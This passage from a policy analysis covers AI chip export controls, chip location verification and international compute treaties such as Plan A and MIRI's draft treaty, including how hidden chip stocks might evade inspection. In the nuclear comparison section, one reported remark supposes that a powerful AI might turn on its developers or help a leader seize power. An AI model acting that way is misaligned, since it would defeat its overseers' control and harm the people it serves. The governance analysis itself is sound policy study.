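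These numbers mostly measure how well BIS enforces a ban. They are weak evidence of whether licensed buyers such as G42 keep their promises, because licensed buyers, unlike smugglers, risk losing future deliveries. They do show that BIS often loses track of chips after export, which leaves it unable to check any conditions on how those chips are used.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options: inspections, statements from the companies, or a signal from the chip itself. The last is the most demanding. In rough outline, a trusted server in a known place would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign a reply with a secret key. No signal travels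 faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the key is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds can't be there.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't pass as a nearby one unless someone extracts its key and puts it in another device. Location checks would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip that really is in Singapore, so neither these checks nor the November rule is enough without the other.

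The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill also have an interest in it, because they develop location technology.

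Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" audits, not unannounced ones, and lets the Commerce Department choose among the methods. The bill also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If Congress passed it in December 2026, exporters could ship another year's production before they had to comply.

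AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by 8 December the House had added the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the package within days, with support from both parties.

### Duties missing from the export terms

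| Rule or approval | Quantity | Main conditions | Who checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, small orders | About 1,700 H100s a year per buyer | Direct sale, buyer not from an embargoed country | Buyer certifies, exporter reports | Never enforced |
| Diffusion Rule, ordinary licences | About 50,000 H100s per country, or 100,000 with assurances | Licence for each export | BIS | Never enforced |
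| Diffusion Rule, approved operators | Shares by location, or a limit per country | Security, vetting, records, audits | BIS and other agencies | Never enforced |
| Gulf approvals | 35,000 GB300s per company | Security and reporting | BIS | Approved November 2025 |
| China rule | Half of each product's US sales | US supply, testing, security, customer checks | Laboratory, exporter, BIS | Took effect January 2026 |
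| March draft | Boundaries at about 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s | Approval, inspections, government commitments, investment | US government | Withdrawn within weeks |
| Remote-access rule | About 760 H100s for companies from embargoed countries | Licence, checks on ownership | Exporters, data centres, BIS | Took effect November 2026 |

Only two of the seven duties in a set of safe compute practices, security and customer checks, appear regularly in these conditions. None of the published conditions requires a safety case before training, outside tests of the model, or proof that the holder can stop a training run. A buyer in an allied country could have met every requirement of the Diffusion Rule and then trained a model with 10^27 FLOP without testing it.

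The omissions fit officials' aims, which were to keep chips and models away from China, prevent theft, preserve an American lead and sell American products. An untested model trained in an allied country threatens none of those aims. The United States also has no domestic licence that imposes such safety duties, so it would have been asking foreign buyers for promises it does not ask of OpenAI or Google.

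BIS has many of the powers it would need to impose a safety condition. It can define a quantity, require a certificate, review an application and refuse the next shipment. But from January 2025 to November 2026 it announced a worldwide quota, dropped it, made private deals, opened sales to China, withdrew a tiered draft and extended licensing to rented chips. A foreign company could therefore spend heavily to meet terms that no longer applied a year later, while a competitor that waited would have saved the money.

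## Proposals to make a country's chip supply depend on its AI rules

American export controls mostly set terms for the company that buys the chips. Several proposals would instead set terms for the buyer's country, which could import advanced chips only while it held its AI developers to an agreed standard. The Diffusion Rule and the March 2026 draft moved slightly toward this by asking some foreign governments for commitments, but neither came into force.

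Making a country's chip supply depend on its AI rules would close a gap in domestic licensing. Under domestic licensing alone, Northgate could avoid its eight-clause commitment by renting chips in a country that had no such law. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven" and doubts that states with strict rules would want to supply one. Exporters could also assess one foreign regulator instead of auditing every foreign data centre, which would leave them less to check but would only help if the regulator were honest and competent.

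### Certified countries and shared benefits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt and enforce the agreed rules. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI hardware to those countries. Belfield compares the scheme with the international bodies for aviation and shipping and with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The FATF assesses how well each country supervises its banks, rather than inspecting the banks itself, and publishes a list of countries that supervise them badly.

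Certifying countries takes few inspectors, but withdrawing a certificate is a blunt penalty. If a regulator failed to control one developer, every company and university in the country could lose access to new chips, so members would hesitate to withdraw a large trading partner's certificate.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes giving countries more in return for joining. The United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, would lead a group open to most states that accept three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits (especially with poorer members), and keep non-members from building or obtaining high-risk models. The common rules would cover only models with dangerous capabilities, and each country could regulate other models as it liked.

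The benefits might be cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state could collect shared chips and model weights and then leave. Sharing access to a model hosted abroad reduces this risk, since the host can cut it off.

O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international organisation regulate their AI companies directly. Members would instead negotiate standards and write them into their own laws. The organisation's experts would inspect, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use intelligence and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. The arrangement works best if governments regulate in good faith and private companies do most frontier development, since a government that builds frontier AI for its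 own security services would have to police itself.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that complied with the agency's standards. A state would qualify by making a verifiable commitment to "safe and secure chips practices". If it failed to comply, deliveries would stop until it complied again.

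The agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which would test models, share the results and help governments agree on standards. It would start with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised and had the level of security the policy required. Inspections would come last and cover only the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering.

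The chip agreement has four phases of its own. In the first, governments would give every advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In the second, sellers would keep records showing who was responsible for each chip, and auditors would check them at random. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be held responsible. In the third, members would require chips to have built-in security features. Members would refuse large supplies to countries outside the agency's regime only in the fourth phase.

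Governments could complete the first three phases just to enforce existing export controls better, and decide on the fourth later. That makes the plan easier to start than a grand treaty, though Belfield expects building the institutions to take years or decades.

### Plan A and the MIRI treaty

The two strictest designs both include China as a partner from the start. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which an agreement between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction.

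Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments would gain control of the chips. They would order chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, with inspectors from both sides present. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which are easy to spot, and expect to find 98.5% of the chips. They would then move the chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres where each side could audit the other. The monitoring technology would need another year or two of development.

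Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project's team, explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, that each country would still regulate its own companies. Developers would have to publish their research, though conversations with customers would stay private. The United States and China would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but would have little say in decisions.

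A country that broke the agreement would lose existing computing capacity as well as future chip deliveries. Each side would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the rival government to keep working. The proposal's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

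MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would halt progress towards superintelligence instead of slowing it. It would strictly limit training runs, ban some AI research, and gather chips into monitored facilities, where members could keep using existing AI. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could later admit other states with power over AI development. Scher and colleagues want a small council so that it can change the rules quickly.

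They also want the treaty to reach countries that don't sign. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would offer its members security and access to AI infrastructure. It would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against other countries, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary.

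*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would similarly reserve AI chips and the capacity to make them for the treaty's parties. A party that suspected a hidden cluster could demand a challenge inspection. *Article X* allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, unless a majority of the council changes the limit. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. If intelligence agencies had narrowed the location of a secret site to 100 equally likely buildings, 20 inspections would have a one-in-five chance of finding it.

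| Design | What members promise | What they gain | Who decides | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | To enforce agreed rules at home | Trade in AI goods and perhaps hardware | A body that certifies countries | It loses its certificate |
| O'Keefe | To regulate AI, share benefits and restrict outsiders | Chips, models and other aid | Members, who negotiate standards | Expulsion, with loss of hardware and software |
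| Belfield | To meet the agency's standards and track chips | Large chip imports | The agency on standards, supplier states on exports | No new chips until it complies |
| Plan A | To use audited sites, publish research and respect the ceiling | A slower race and access to others' research | Mainly the United States and China | Its newer data centres are open to destruction |
| Scher and colleagues | To keep chips in monitored facilities and halt advances | Less risk of superintelligence, use of existing AI | A council led by the United States and China | Sanctions, then disruption of its project |

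### How far chips resemble uranium

Most of these designs borrow from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that non-proliferation treaties commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. These states may have nuclear material for energy, but must declare how much they have and where. International inspectors check the accounts, take measurements and watch the facilities. Exporters may supply nuclear material and processing equipment only under these safeguards. In the AI designs, a chip registry would serve as the equivalent of the nuclear accounts, and access to advanced chips as the equivalent of access to civilian nuclear technology.

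Chips would in some ways be easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Advanced AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips in 2024, so controls on them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. Critics object that AI is software and so is nothing like uranium. Belfield agrees about finished models, but points out that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and power.

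Chips also go out of date, whereas enriched uranium stays useful for decades. A country that lost its supply of new chips would therefore fall behind, but only slowly, like a company refused new chips. With a million H100-equivalents already installed, it could perform 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation, about six times Grok 4's estimated training compute. Exporters could stop such a training run only if they could shut down the chips remotely.

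Unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls severalfold a year as technology improves. A cap on a country's chip stock would therefore permit more dangerous models each year unless members kept lowering it. Models are also easy to copy, so stealing one doesn't leave a gap in the inventory as stealing a warhead does, and cutting off chips doesn't recover the stolen copy.

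O'Keefe considers the range of peaceful uses the most glaring difference between AI chips and highly enriched uranium. The uranium has few such uses, but a country without AI chips would lose tools for medicine, research and ordinary business. The promise of access to chips is therefore more attractive than its nuclear equivalent, but a threat to exclude a friendly state is harder to carry out.

Kokotajlo sees another difference that favours an agreement. Nuclear weapons pose little danger to the country that owns them, while a powerful AI might turn on its own developers or help a leader seize power at home. This danger gives a government a reason to accept limits even if its rivals cheat a little, unless it expects to keep control of its AI.

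The nuclear precedent also suggests that agreeing on inspections could take a long time. The IAEA began in 1957, but states agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s. Belfield adds that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, because they feared for their trade secrets. AI developers would have similar fears, and their technology is changing much faster than nuclear technology did while states were working out the IAEA's inspections.

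### China and the supplier states

Belfield expects a chip agreement to begin among American allies, without China. Countries that failed certification could then turn to Huawei, which makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia worldwide but might make enough for a small country. In 2024 Belfield thought that smuggling was relatively insignificant and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years or decades away. The view on smuggling now looks doubtful, because Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide a third of China's compute.

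Belfield also argues that a conditional agreement would be fairer to China than existing controls, because China could regain access to chips by accepting verified safeguards. Since January 2026, however, the United States has considered sales of H200s to China case by case, without requiring China to regulate AI in any particular way. This weakens the offer, because a government gains less from passing a safety law if it can buy good chips without one.

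Including China from the start would bring Huawei and China's chip factories into the accounts. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would want such an invasive arrangement. It estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. Beijing might not see an eight-month gap as fatal. A reply from the Plan A team concedes that this would weaken China's motive, but says that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

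Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks there may be no terms that both the United States and China would accept. Chinese leaders could understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control. Giving China access to American research and time to catch up would make the deal more attractive to China but less acceptable to the United States. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to China like containment. The United States gives up much of its lead in the AI 2040 scenario, going from ten times as much compute as China before the deal to less than twice as much in 2040.

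Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. This avoids waiting for a treaty, but China might decline and use the time to catch up.

Smaller states complain instead that a chip agreement would leave power with the suppliers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons, and Belfield accepts that a chip agreement could seem just as unfair. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no effective frontier AI rules when Belfield wrote, might resent being told to pass some. O'Keefe would limit the power of the strongest members through formal procedures and let the countries that receive benefits help design them. Those procedures might restrain the suppliers, but only the suppliers could withhold chips.

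Buyers would also have to trust the suppliers to keep to the agreed terms. A country can take years to pass an AI law and staff a regulator, and Washington's recent record suggests that the export terms could change before that work was finished.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands do not all want the same things, and Friedman points out that each would bargain for security guarantees, exemptions or access to technology. Canada and Mongolia might not agree to host data centres placed there because a rival could destroy them. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on those terms. Mowshowitz thinks this would be one of the easier problems if the money were good enough.

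### Reasons to stay in a deal

Inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but Friedman's central objection is that they can't give it a reason to keep doing so after an election, a technical breakthrough or a shift in power. Plan A largely shares this worry. According to Friedman, it estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. It also considers governments unlikely to adopt the plan, with odds of 3–15% by Friedman's account and 5–20% in Kokotajlo's interview.

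Arms control offers mixed precedents. Astral Codex Ten says the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades. Tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two and to reward members with rapid economic growth along the way.

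Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the longer Plan A lasted, the more dangerous its breakdown would be. The plan pauses software progress around 2030 but lets the world's stock of chips grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With 100 times as much, it would be 25 times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and might take a day by 2040.

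Plan A relies on the threat of destroying data centres to prevent this. Davidson doubts that anyone would detect a violation and act on it within days, but is most concerned that leaders would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. The same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres after a violation, since the United States would then destroy China's. Punishment would also have to include destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Friedman adds that such exposed assets could tempt a government to strike first or to destroy them during a false alarm.

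Davidson leans towards stopping the growth of the chip stock first and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If this went badly, governments could still add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already paid for. A reply from the plan's side in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* counters that growth in hardware keeps the monitored projects ahead, because secret projects can copy new algorithms but not new chips. Davidson agrees that leaks are a serious drawback and suggests tighter security and algorithms that work well only on very large clusters.

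A limit on chip stocks is safer than more chips at monitored sites if the main danger is that members openly abandon the agreement. The reverse is true if the main danger is a secret project. The choice depends partly on how many chips a government could hide.

### Undeclared chips and disputed evidence

A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal and ran the operation well. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery. That many could perform 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation, nearly five times what today's leading models take. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project still calculates that a hidden project would need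 more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Members of the team disagreed about how to model such projects and remain very uncertain about them.

Inspectors also need a reliable starting count to tell how many chips are missing, but that count can be very uncertain. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as the median secret project would have. Friedman objects that Plan A is not "trustless", as its supporters call it, because each side must trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules for classifying what they find.

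A factory registry would gradually reduce this problem. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and the registry recorded every new chip, the chips made before it began would fall to 40% of the total after one year and about 6% after three. Under a treaty that stopped chip production, the older chips' share would not shrink this way, so enforcement would have to rely more on searching for them.

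Governments can disagree even when the evidence is good. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between them. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. A state deciding whether to place its data centres within a rival's reach would want to know how such disputes would be settled. Plan A's authors reply that they would welcome a better mechanism, and that public research combined with case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

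The lack of a procedure also makes the threat of destruction less credible. Radar can show that a missile is on its way, but determining whether a violation involving AI has occurred might depend on the opinion of experts, who often disagree. Algorism, a weaker source because its author drafted the essay with AI systems, notes that in several of the possible failures Plan A itself lists, monitors detect the danger and officials explain it away.

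An agreement that covers nearly all compute would also give governments new powers over their own citizens. Under Plan A, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their conversations. Monitors could have access to most other AI use, and according to the critique, little would stop a government from abusing that access. The plan's authors reply that it would still work with a much larger private share. They also expect published research and competition among many developers to make abuse harder than it would be without a deal.

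Some people reject Plan A because it permits too much. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects researchers working with AI to reach wrong conclusions about how to make superintelligence safe. Soares prefers a complete shutdown, but thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to one. Friedman would start much smaller, with mutual notifications, limited inspections of declared civilian clusters and some relief from export controls in return. These steps would reveal little about secret projects, but each government could learn whether the other keeps small promises before having to rely on larger ones.

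### Official moves in 2026

Governments called for more cooperation on AI in late 2026, but as reported, none of the main initiatives makes a country's access to chips depend on its AI rules. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

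On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The framework could include compute, since the 2025 United Nations brief named the size of computing resources as something states might verify.

A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so most of the important suppliers would take part in the negotiations, though Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a member.

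China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements are some evidence that China sees danger in AI, but neither is reported to include an offer to limit its chips or admit inspectors.

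The American data-centre moratorium bill is the clearest official text that would tie a country's chip supply to its laws. It would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.
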